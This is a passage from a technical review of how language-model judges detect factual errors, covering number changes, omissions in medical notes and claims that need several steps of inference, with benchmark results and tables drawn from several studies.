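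Besides distance, the rows may also differ in the kind of change they contain. Relative distance is a poor measure for years, because moving the Harwick bridge's opening by 50 years, from 1931 to 1981, changes the number by less than 3%.

### Digits, tokens and numerical size

An older experiment on arithmetic suggests that the number of changed characters can affect detection more than the size of the numerical error. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's answer, and asked them to accept or reject the answer. Of the 600 answers, 300 were correct. The other 300 had one digit replaced, digits added or removed, or the sign reversed.

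| Model | Accuracy without a warning | Accuracy with a warning that the calculator could be wrong | Change it noticed most readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92% | 95% | Reversed sign |
| Gemini 1.5 | 92% | 94% | Reversed sign |
| Command-R+ | 83% | 89% | Wrong last digit |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 86% | Wrong magnitude |
| Command-R | 62% | 64% | Wrong magnitude |

Rejection rates rose with the number of character edits between the wrong answer and the right one, but showed no such link with the numerical difference. An error can be small by one measure and large by the other. Changing 123 to −123 takes one edit but moves the value by 246, while changing it to 119 takes two edits and moves the value by only 4.

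One possible reason is tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. A tokeniser may keep a short number whole but split a longer one into pieces. These pieces are symbols, so the model has to learn how they relate to numerical size. For example, 1999 and 2000 are consecutive but share no digits, while 1999 and 1099 are 900 apart but differ in only one digit. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models noticed different errors because they represent and split numbers differently, but they did not test this by changing only the tokeniser.

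Arithmetic also allows shortcuts for checking an answer. Most models detected a wrong last digit more readily than a wrong digit elsewhere, although an error in the last digit changes the value least. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, so 120 × 131 must end in zero. A detector that checks "15,720 visitors" against a document cannot use this rule. The models were also better at checking arithmetic problems that they could solve themselves, and they rejected far fewer wrong answers when the correct answer was above a million.

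These results do not necessarily conflict with the multiplication test by Yeats and colleagues, in which larger shifts were easier to detect. A shift of several hundred usually changes more digits than a shift of less than ten, so that test did not separate the size of the shift from the number of changed characters either.

### An experiment that would isolate size

A search found no study that continuously varies the relative size of a single planted error. Such an experiment could start with source sentences that each contain one number and plant errors ranging from a fraction of a percent to several times the original, while keeping the sentence, source, prompt and number of errors the same.

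A test of how an error's size affects detection would also have to separate the change in a number's value from the change in its digits. Replacing one digit of 4,821,375 can give 4,821,376, 4,831,375 or 5,821,375. The first is almost identical in value, the second is 0.2% higher and the third is 21% higher, but each differs from the original by one digit. Repeating the test with numbers written in words and with models that use different tokenisers would show whether the effect of size depends on how the number is written or tokenised. Errors in dates would need their own scale, in days or years.

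To measure false alarms, the experiment would also need to include correct roundings, ranges and unit conversions, and its instructions would need to state how much rounding is acceptable. With about 400 texts at each error size, the experiment would measure a detection rate near 90% to within 3 percentage points.

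## Facts left out

A detector can compare a wrong name or number with the source, but an omission gives it nothing to compare. The summary for lorry drivers leaves out the Harwick bridge's closure, yet every claim in it is correct. To find the omission, the detector has to check whether each fact in the source appears in the summary.

A detector also needs some way to determine which facts belong in the summary, because every summary leaves out most of its source. The missing closure matters only because the readers drive lorries, whereas a wrong opening date is an error for any reader.

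### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest form of the task, in which every omission counts. It gave language models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list what was missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and records of changes to software (GitHub pull requests). The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have found every deletion by comparing them line by line.

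The models did much worse than that. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1, 71%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 70%, both with reasoning switched on. GPT-4o scored 42%. Fu and colleagues then gave three models the opposite task of finding lines that were in the copy but not in the original:

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, deleted lines | 73.5% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
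| Poems, added lines | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Software changes, deleted lines | 35.7% | 31.3% | 29.0% |
| Software changes, added lines | 97.1% | 92.1% | 86.2% |

The average gap is 57 percentage points, but the added lines were unusually easy to spot. They came from a collection of Harry Potter text, and the prompt included an instruction to look for lines about Harry Potter. Such a line stands out in a poem or a piece of code even without the original to compare against. Adding lines from similar poems would be a fairer comparison and would probably shrink the gap.

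Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that transformers (the design behind most language models) use to draw on information elsewhere in a text. Every token has a key, which works roughly like a label, and the model gives most weight to the tokens whose keys match the information needed at that point. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, so it has no keys to match.

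To test this idea, they put a marker with the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average F1 rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, though less. These gains fit the explanation, but the markers also show the number and location of the deletions, which would help whatever the mechanism. Getting evidence about attention itself would require examining the models' internals.

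Fewer deletions seemed to make the task harder. When the deletion rate varied between 0% and 50%, scores on poems and number sequences were lower for documents with few deletions. Fu and colleagues suggest that higher rates produce longer unbroken gaps, which a model can fill by copying a continuous passage. F1 scoring may also explain part of the difference, because a model that wrongly lists the same number of lines each time has lower precision when fewer lines are missing.

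Reasoning raised Claude's average only from 67% to 70% and Gemini's from 64% to 71%, and it used about 8,000 extra tokens per document. The newest of the 14 models date from early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

### Removing a fact from a medical note

Outside such tests, a text usually rewords its source's facts, and there is no list of the facts it should contain. Fox and colleagues studied this harder task by having a judge check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Several companies sell AI scribes, which are programs that draft these notes. In three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-drafted notes.

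To measure detection, they needed notes from which a known fact was certainly missing. They made them as follows:

1. A language model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note. Three further model checks look for items that are unsupported, trivial or drawn from outside the transcript.
2. The list then serves to correct an existing reference note of the same consultation. All 98 reference notes from two public collections differed from their transcripts in at least one important way.
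3. A map shows every place where the corrected note states each fact. About a third of the facts appear more than once.
4. An edit deletes one fact from the note, either completely or so that some trace remains.
5. Models from different families check that the deletion worked and that the note still reads naturally. Only 71 of 126 complete removals passed, and Fox and colleagues excluded the rest.

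The first step recovered 646 of 650 known facts from consultations that the researchers had scripted. Each deleted fact is therefore about as certain to be absent as checking by models can establish.

The evaluation used 495 minimal pairs from 112 consultations. The flawed note had an added or altered statement in 202 pairs and an omission in 293. Of the omissions, 150 removed the fact completely, 86 left a fragment of it, and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. In one published example, the examination section no longer records a critical finding, but the doctor's impression still refers to it.

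### Added errors and missing facts

Fox and colleagues built eight judges from one GPT-family model by varying three settings. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the results averaged.

| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Correct notes flagged |
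|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
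| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges detected commissions well (paired discrimination of 0.79 to 0.94) but omissions poorly (0.50 to 0.63). When judging single notes, the best judge flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

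The best judge also did well on commissions that Fox and colleagues had not planted. Its AUROC was 0.81 on the 300 medical texts in their two-prompt comparison, which come from MEDEC, a physician-labelled collection, but only 0.58 on omissions. With false alarms held at 10%, it caught 51% of the MEDEC errors. The MEDEC texts have no transcript to check against, however, so the two tasks differ somewhat.

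The gap is also unlikely to be due to when the pairs were made. All the commission pairs came from an earlier round and most of the omission pairs from a later one. But when Fox and colleagues counted only the later omissions, the gap for the best judge grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329.

For that judge, omissions were harder to detect when more of the fact survived:

| What remained in the note | Pairs | Paired discrimination |
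|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 0.690 |
| A fragment of the fact | 86 | 0.607 |
| A full restatement elsewhere | 57 | 0.526 |

The importance of the fact mattered less. Paired discrimination was 0.683 for facts graded critical, 0.586 for supporting facts and 0.568 for peripheral ones. Critical facts made up 57% of complete removals but 39% of restatements, which could explain some of the decline in the table. But if importance had the same effect in every row, this difference would account for only about 0.015 of the 0.164 drop from the first row to the last.

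A more direct test was less conclusive. Fox and colleagues removed each of 45 facts twice, once completely and once partially. The judges flagged the complete removals more often, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.54).

### More flags, more false alarms

Asking about completeness mainly moved the judges' threshold for flagging notes. With single yes-or-no answers, they flagged 40.3% of omissions, up from 9.6%, but also 31.8% of correct notes, up from 8.9%. Asking for a score instead lowered both rates. Asking eight times instead of once improved paired discrimination by only about 0.04 on average, and in three of the four comparisons it slightly raised both detection and false alarms.

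One change of wording helped without adding false alarms. The prompt for a judge that Fox and colleagues' company uses in its own product originally said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line made little difference, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% with the original prompt to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings. The judge's paired discrimination on omissions still reached only 0.556.

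Fox and colleagues also tried GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. It runs a prompt on training examples, has a language model read a description of the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. The best-scoring prompt from an exploratory run flagged 23.0% of omissions and 21.9% of correct notes. It had flagged only 9% of the 22 correct notes used during development.

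A more careful run used 45 consultations for learning, 20 for choosing prompts and 47 for a final test. The best new prompt for judging whole notes improved paired discrimination by 0.004 on the final test. A prompt for a different detector, which checks facts one at a time, gained 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used for selection but lost 2.3 points on the 47 test consultations. The earlier gain may have been chance, because only 11 pairs changed, 8 for the better and 3 for the worse.

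The exploratory prompt still contained a useful procedure, which was to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The judge could not carry it out because the test allowed no reasoning and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues had independently built a series of model calls around the same procedure. It turns the open question of whether anything is missing into many narrower questions about named facts:

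1. One model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation. Since it never sees the note, the note's gaps cannot influence the list.
2. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. Another check looks again for any fact marked absent and requires a quotation if it finds one.
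5. The system flags the note if at least one critical fact is absent.

The final rule, about critical facts, matters because averaging over all the facts hides a single omission, just as averaging over all the words in a summary hides a single wrong word. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On the consultations set aside for testing, a threshold on this percentage caught 7.6% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. The critical-fact rule caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

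The list accounted for about 30% of the improvement on omissions, and the checking step, which gives a separate verdict on each item, accounted for the rest. When an ordinary judge received the list in its prompt but still gave one score for the whole note, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Separate verdicts on the items in a similar list brought it to 0.786.

The quality of the list also matters. A cruder version of the method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that missed any of them. Its coverage score ranked 82% of omission pairs correctly, but the method flagged 98.7% of correct notes, because no real note includes every fact a model can extract from a transcript.

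The second successful method was GEPA's exploratory prompt, this time with up to 12,000 tokens for reasoning and an answer. It does the listing and checking in one call and returns a score from 0 to 10. Correct notes usually got a 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored lower.

| | Series of model calls | Single call with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
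| Correct notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, commissions | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation from the transcript | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

(The flag rates for the single call come from three runs, with a note counted as flagged if at least two runs flagged it. Individual runs caught 39% to 41% of omissions, with 6% to 10% false alarms.)

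At these settings, d′ is about 1.2 for both methods and about 0.1 for the best of the eight original judges. The single call's higher detection rate therefore seems to come from flagging notes more readily, not from separating the notes better. These estimates are rough because the false-alarm rates are based on 3 and 7 flagged notes out of 112.

Neither method can easily be adjusted to match the other's balance between catching omissions and avoiding false alarms. With a stricter threshold, the single call caught only 14.3% of omissions, with a 0.9% false alarm rate. When the series of calls also flagged missing supporting facts, it caught 59.0% of omissions but raised false alarms on 35.7% of correct notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

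The two methods differ most on commissions. An invented statement leaves all the listed facts in place, so it doesn't lower the share of them that the note covers. Anyone using the series of calls would need a second detector for added and altered statements.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither method could find omissions when the note restated the fact elsewhere. The rule about critical facts flagged none of those 57 notes, and the single call flagged 4 (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate. The single call detected 53.3% of complete removals and 27.9% of removals that left a fragment of the fact.

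The method that checks facts one by one looks for the fact anywhere in the note, so it finds the second mention and correctly marks the fact as present. Whether the note is flawed is debatable, since the information is still there. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, though, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where someone reading only the relevant section would miss it. In 37 of the 61 it was in the assessment and plan, so a person reading the whole note could usually still find it.

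Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, but did not test this. Checking this way would turn the problem into one of misplaced information and add the difficulty of deciding where each fact belongs.

### How much depends on the set-up

The eight original judges had to answer without reasoning, a setting chosen to match the cost and speed that companies usually accept. Fox and colleagues later gave several prompts a reasoning budget and tested them on the 47 consultations set aside earlier. The scores are paired discrimination on omissions:

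| Prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Score for support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the list of facts supplied | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written omission prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA's exploratory prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |

Reasoning closed almost half the gap between the plain judge and checking each fact separately, which scored 0.786 on the same pairs. Reasoning also improved discrimination on commissions, so omissions remained harder to detect, although that comparison has only 20 commission pairs.

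The results also raise doubts about how much GEPA's instructions helped. When the model could reason under both prompts, the plain prompt ranked omission pairs as well as GEPA's did. The advantage of GEPA's prompt was that it gave correct notes a score of exactly 10, which made it easy to set a threshold. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would do the same with reasoning.

Changing the model made more difference for single notes. With a Gemini-family judge, two of the original prompts scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so omissions were still harder to detect. But the better prompt now caught about 20% of omissions in single notes, with a false-alarm rate between 0.9% and 3.6%. When both methods had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the judge caught 16.5% of omissions and the fact-by-fact rule caught 22.1%. The fact-by-fact rule's advantage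 was therefore much smaller with this model. Reasoning can't be turned off in the Gemini service, so the improvement could come from the model, the reasoning or both.

The fact-by-fact method also resembles the way Fox and colleagues built the benchmark. Both start by using the same model to list the facts in a transcript. If that model tends to pick out particular kinds of fact, the detector will find the planted omissions more easily. The cruder version with 62 facts is some evidence against this, because it used different prompts and a different model for the list and still scored 0.801 on the same held-out pairs. But it takes the same general approach, so there could still be a bias towards facts that are easy to list.

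A physician, who was one of the study's authors, also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the physician sided with the fact-by-fact method every time, though in six of the notes the method had simply found the planted omission. The same physician checked ten facts that the method had labeled critical and missing. All ten seemed medically relevant, but only one seemed critical at first, and six did after a second look with more context.

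Fox works for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and the authors designed the method they recommend. They disclose this interest and have released the benchmark, the prompts and the judgements on it, so other researchers can check the results.

Both methods also raised many false alarms on real notes. Fox and colleagues tested them on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of the notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The fact-by-fact method caught 51.7% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 22.4% of the others, while the single call caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed. With a new threshold, the single call caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. The best original judge, at its old threshold, caught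 29.9% and flagged 9.8%.

### Other tests of missing information

Two studies from other institutions found similar weaknesses. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether judges could tell complete from incomplete answers to patients' medical questions. An answer was incomplete if it lacked safety-relevant information that clinicians considered necessary. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 mini and the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B. Each used several scoring guides.

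The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. Prompts with worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information raised the average detection rate from about 27% to 57%, but average AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.57, much as it did when Fox and colleagues' test asked about completeness. The study had no planted commissions for comparison, so it doesn't show whether omissions were harder to detect than other errors.

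The judge could also be right by accident when it called an answer incomplete. In one case, a clinician objected that an answer about exercise in pregnancy did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge called the same answer incomplete because it lacked warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. The judge and the clinician fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of the answers that both called incomplete.

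DeLucia and colleagues also tried a checklist, with less success than Fox and colleagues had. On MedExpert, a set of 540 answers annotated by clinicians, a model wrote criteria for each question and then checked the answer against them. AUROC was 0.50 to 0.51. The model had no transcript to take facts from, so it had to decide from its own knowledge what a complete answer would contain. A checklist seems to help only if it includes the facts a complete answer needs.

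On a second dataset, judges with clinician-written criteria reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93. But that result is circular, because GPT-4.1 had produced the "correct" verdicts by checking the same criteria. DeLucia and colleagues excluded the result from their main analysis.

The effect also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys (lists of everything that should count as correct) and asked models to review them. According to the summary of their results, the models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the ratio is about three to one. On that measure, the models found 30% of the wrong inclusions and 9% of the omissions, and the uncertainty range for the 9% figure includes zero.

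Chen and colleagues also found that some models have difficulty making a complete list. Given a short list of words, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.77 when it judged one word at a time against a rule, such as whether the word contains a double letter. When it had to write out all the matching words at once, its F1 fell to 0.48. The gap almost disappeared for GPT-5.1 with reasoning. A detector that begins by listing facts could have the same problem, since it won't look for facts missing from its list. The near-perfect recovery of facts from scripted consultations suggests that incomplete lists were not the main obstacle in the medical notes.

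Human reviewers may not share the judges' weakness with omissions. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to Fox and colleagues' account of the study, physicians caught omissions about as often as wrong statements, finding roughly a quarter to a third of each.

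The comparison is indirect because the physicians read short messages without a source document, and Fox and colleagues ran no human test of their own. Other published detection rates for human reviewers, mostly from easier tasks, go as high as 92%. None of the human detection rates that Fox and colleagues collected is for facts missing from one part of a note but restated in another.

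## Claims that need several steps of inference to check

A detector can check one listed fact against a medical note by finding one matching passage. Some claims have no single passage that confirms or refutes them, so the detector must find several pieces of evidence, combine them and compare the result with the claim. Each of these pieces is called a hop.

### A false claim made of names from the source

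Take another invented source:

> Ellen Marsh designed the Harwick bridge. Thomas Reid designed the Corley bridge. Marsh came from Leeds, and Reid came from Hull.

The claim "The designer of the Harwick bridge came from Hull" is false, although the source mentions both the bridge and Hull. Checking it takes two steps. The detector has to find that Marsh designed the bridge, and then that Marsh came from Leeds, before it can compare Leeds with Hull.

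A detector such as SummaC, which compares a claim with one source sentence at a time, finds no support for either this claim or the true version with Leeds, because no single sentence connects the Harwick bridge with a city. Counting the words each version shares with the source doesn't distinguish them either, since the number is the same for both.

The share of claims that need several steps of inference depends heavily on the collection. More than 87% of the claims in FEVER, a widely used set of claims about Wikipedia, need only one article to check. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), people who had read a novel wrote minimal pairs of true and false claims about it. In an annotated subset, 12.4% of the pairs needed only one or two sentences to check, 39.7% a longer passage, and 47.9% reasoning over the whole book.

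### How small errors add up

Suppose a detector resolves each hop correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and guesses whenever at least one of h hops fails. It is then right whenever every hop succeeds and half the time otherwise:

accuracy = p^h + ½ × (1 − p^h) = ½ × (1 + p^h)

With p = 0.9, accuracy falls as follows:

| Hops | Chance that every hop succeeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
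| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 81% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 82.8% |

A detector that seems nearly perfect on simple claims could be wrong about one in six claims that need four steps of inference to check, even if no single step is harder.

The decline in the table depends heavily on the independence assumption. If a detector resolves every hop for familiar subjects and fails on every hop for obscure ones, its accuracy stays at 95% however many hops there are. Real detectors probably fall between these two cases, so their accuracy would decline more slowly than in the table.

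The assumption about guessing is also doubtful, but it affects the kind of mistake more than the number. A detector that gets one hop wrong will usually reach a result that doesn't match the claim, and so reject it. The rejection is correct if the claim is false, though for the wrong reason, and a false alarm if the claim is true. If this happened every time, balanced accuracy would follow the same formula, but all the mistakes would be false alarms. At four hops the detector would catch every error and flag 34% of correct claims. A detector that skips hops and accepts any claim with familiar names would instead miss false claims.

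### HoVer separates finding evidence from using it

*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first large collection of claims that require up to four Wikipedia articles to check. Paid workers turned question-and-answer pairs into two-hop claims, which require two articles, then added hops by replacing names with descriptions from other articles. For example, one claim says that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year. The three-hop version refers to Carpentier only as the rookie of the year in the 1997 season of CART, an American racing series. One four-hop version also refers to the car only as the model that another driver, Trevor Bayne, drives.

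Workers and programs made unsupported claims by negating a claim, swapping a word or name, or making the claim more specific or more general. The collection has about 26,000 claims. Jiang and colleagues merged the labels "refuted" and "not enough information" because even trained annotators could not consistently tell them apart.

The researchers tested the search for evidence separately from the verdict. For the verdicts, they used BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they had trained on the collection.

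| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims for which a word search found every needed article in its top 100 | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Accuracy of BERT, given all the evidence | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy of BERT, given only the claim | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy of people, given all the evidence | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% |

Systems get much worse at finding the evidence as the number of hops grows. A claim that replaces a name with a description no longer contains the word that would lead a search to the right article. But when BERT was given all the evidence, its accuracy didn't fall steadily with the number of hops.

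That result doesn't refute the compounding model, because BERT could judge many claims without reading any evidence. Adding the evidence raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points at two hops, 16 at three and 15 at four. The training data may also have lowered the two-hop score by teaching BERT to accept short claims too readily, since 72% of two-hop claims were supported in the training set but only 46% in the test set.

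The formula fits people's scores better. From their 92.6% at two hops, it predicts 89.3% at three and 86.3% at four, each within about a point of the measured score. But people checked only 100 claims in all, so each score could easily be off by several points.

The same BERT model could also reach correct verdicts without complete evidence. Using evidence that the search had found, it still judged 67.6% of claims correctly. But it both reached the right verdict and had at least one relevant fact from every needed article for only 14.9% of claims. People did both for 81%.

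### Testing the model on newer judges

In *ReflectFact*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent detectors on the same HoVer claims and gave them all the evidence. They scored each detector by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on supported and unsupported claims. Since the two classes are nearly equal in size, macro-F1 should be close to accuracy for a detector that doesn't strongly favour one verdict.

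The predictions below apply the formula to each detector's two-hop score. (This works without knowing p, because the score at two hops determines it.)

| Detector | Two hops, measured | Three hops, predicted | Three hops, measured | Four hops, predicted | Four hops, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReflectFact, using GPT-4o mini | 83.3% | 77.2% | 76.9% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.7% | 69.5% | 73.1% | 64.3% | 68.9% |
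| Qwen3 | 76.1% | 68.8% | 74.5% | 63.6% | 59.7% |
| DeBERTaV3, an entailment classifier | 73.9% | 66.6% | 63.9% | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| FLAN-T5, an older open-weight model | 64.2% | 57.6% | 56.4% | 54.0% | 54.2% |

All five systems scored lower as hops increased, unlike BERT in 2020. The formula fits ReflectFact and FLAN-T5 closely. GPT-4o mini declined less than predicted, as it would if its hops tended to succeed or fail together. Qwen3's score barely fell from two hops to three, then dropped 15 points at four, a pattern that a constant chance of success per hop can't explain. With about 1,000 four-hop claims, chance could produce gaps of around 4 points between predicted and measured scores, so only DeBERTaV3's four-hop score clearly differs from the prediction.

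On EX-FEVER, another collection of claims with two or three hops, the formula predicts 73.4% for GPT-4o mini at three hops, and the measured score was 72.1%. For Qwen3, it predicts 72.8%, and the measured score was 73.0%.

But claims with more hops are also longer. In HoVer, the average length rises from 19 tokens at two hops to 32 at four, and most of the longer claims run over several sentences. A longer claim contains more details that could be wrong and more pronouns to resolve. Neither collection keeps claim length fixed while adding hops, so part of the decline may come from length.

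All of these models are also weak by 2026 standards. The results are evidence of a decline for small judges, but they can't show how steep it would be for a frontier model. A judge that resolved each hop with probability 0.99 would lose only about 1.5 points between one hop and four.

### Errors introduced while checking

ReflectFact tries to reduce mistakes at each hop by splitting the work into stages:

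1. The model looks for a description that stands for a name, finds the name in the evidence and rewrites the claim with it.
2. It breaks the rewritten claim into separate questions and answers each from the evidence.
3. It combines the answers into a verdict.

The first stage can remove the error that the detector is meant to find. In one example, a claim describes a film as a 2017 American black comedy crime film. The evidence identifies the film as *War Dogs*, which came out in a different year. If the detector replaces the whole description with the title, it drops the false year, and the rewritten claim no longer contradicts the evidence.

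To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues have the model review each rewriting or reasoning step in a fact-check and redo any step that looks inconsistent. They also have it answer each question once without the evidence. If that answer matches the one based on the evidence, the model may have relied on memory, so it must answer again and quote the supporting passage.

Removing the review of reasoning steps lowered the score by 2.7 points at two hops, 3.1 at three and 3.8 at four. The compounding model predicts this pattern, because a small improvement at every hop matters more when there are more hops. Of 40 mistakes that Zhao and colleagues examined, 33 seem to have arisen in the second stage, when the model answered separate questions about individual hops, and only 3 when it combined the answers.

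Detectors can also fail to notice that the evidence for one step is missing. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) gives an example from HoVer, a claim that the rugby player Brett Herron's team plays in two named competitions. After one of the supporting facts was removed, a trained classifier still gave a 98.1% probability that the evidence supported the claim. The remaining evidence was on the same topic, which may have been enough for the classifier. This is a single case, and no person had validated it.

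Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) report in *SAFE* that models answering multi-hop questions also often reach the right answer through invalid intermediate steps. In their system, a second model checks each step against the supplied passages while the first is still reasoning, so that a mistake can be corrected before the next step builds on it. Average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks rose by 8.8 percentage points. The study tested question answering rather than claim checking, but its findings suggest that a detector's correct verdict is weak evidence that it resolved every hop.

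### Claims over tables and long documents

Checking a real claim often takes several steps of inference along with arithmetic or a search through a long source. *CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) collected 733 such claims from nine datasets on finance, law, medicine and other subjects. The sources averaged 3,500 tokens, and many contained tables. Checking a claim could require reading a table, searching a long text, calculating, applying specialist knowledge or combining several pieces of evidence, and often required more than one of these.

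Several of the datasets contained only questions and answers. For these, Jacovi and colleagues had language models answer the questions and turned their wrong answers into false claims. The claims therefore contain errors that models actually make, and a judge that made the same error would accept the false claim.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest macro-F1, 68.9%, when it reasoned step by step. It scored 67.2% when it did not. Random guessing would score 50%, and the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored about the same. The scores are low partly because of how the claims were selected, as in FaithBench. Jacovi and colleagues favoured claims that two models had misjudged without seeing the source, and claims on which the models disagreed. In their tests, this lowered scores by 3 to 7 points compared with a random selection.

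CoverBench is also two years old, and its headline score doesn't separate the effect of the number of inference steps from other sources of difficulty. A judge could get a claim wrong because it misread a table, made an arithmetic error or overlooked a sentence on the last page.

### Source length and distance between pieces of evidence

A detector might miss a piece of evidence in a longer source because there is more irrelevant text around it, even if the claim takes no more steps of inference to check. *LongNovel* (2026) gave judges summaries of Chinese and English fiction, with sources ranging from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some summaries had natural errors made by language models. Others were written by humans, and models then inserted errors of one to three kinds, such as reversed causes or events in the wrong order.

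| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

(The scores are balanced accuracy. Replies without a usable verdict counted as wrong, which is how a score can fall well below 50%.)

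*LongNovel* concludes that performance tends to fall as the source grows. Performance did fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, but not for the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash. Chance could also explain many of the smaller changes, since there were only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2 at 100,000 tokens runs from 65% to 82%.

The target length of the summaries also rose with source length, from 900 words to 1,500, so a judge had more statements to check. Even so, detection doesn't seem bound to decline just because the source is longer. *LongNovel* says its errors require checking across chapters, but it doesn't report how many inference steps each one takes, so it can't show whether length hurts detection more when the evidence is scattered.

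The position of the evidence may matter more than the length of the text. *DocScope* (2026) tested how well models answer questions about long documents and recorded which pages contained the evidence. Accuracy fell as the number of evidence pages rose, though not at every step. It fell more clearly as the gaps between those pages grew or as the evidence formed more clusters. Questions with widely separated evidence may also be harder in other ways, and answering a question differs from checking a claim. A cleaner test would keep the claim and the total length fixed and move only the sentences with the evidence.

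### Why splitting the source can make things worse

One way to handle a long source is to split it into chunks and check the claim against each. This works if one chunk contains all the evidence, but it fails for the claim about the Harwick bridge's designer if Marsh's name is in one chunk and her home town is in another.

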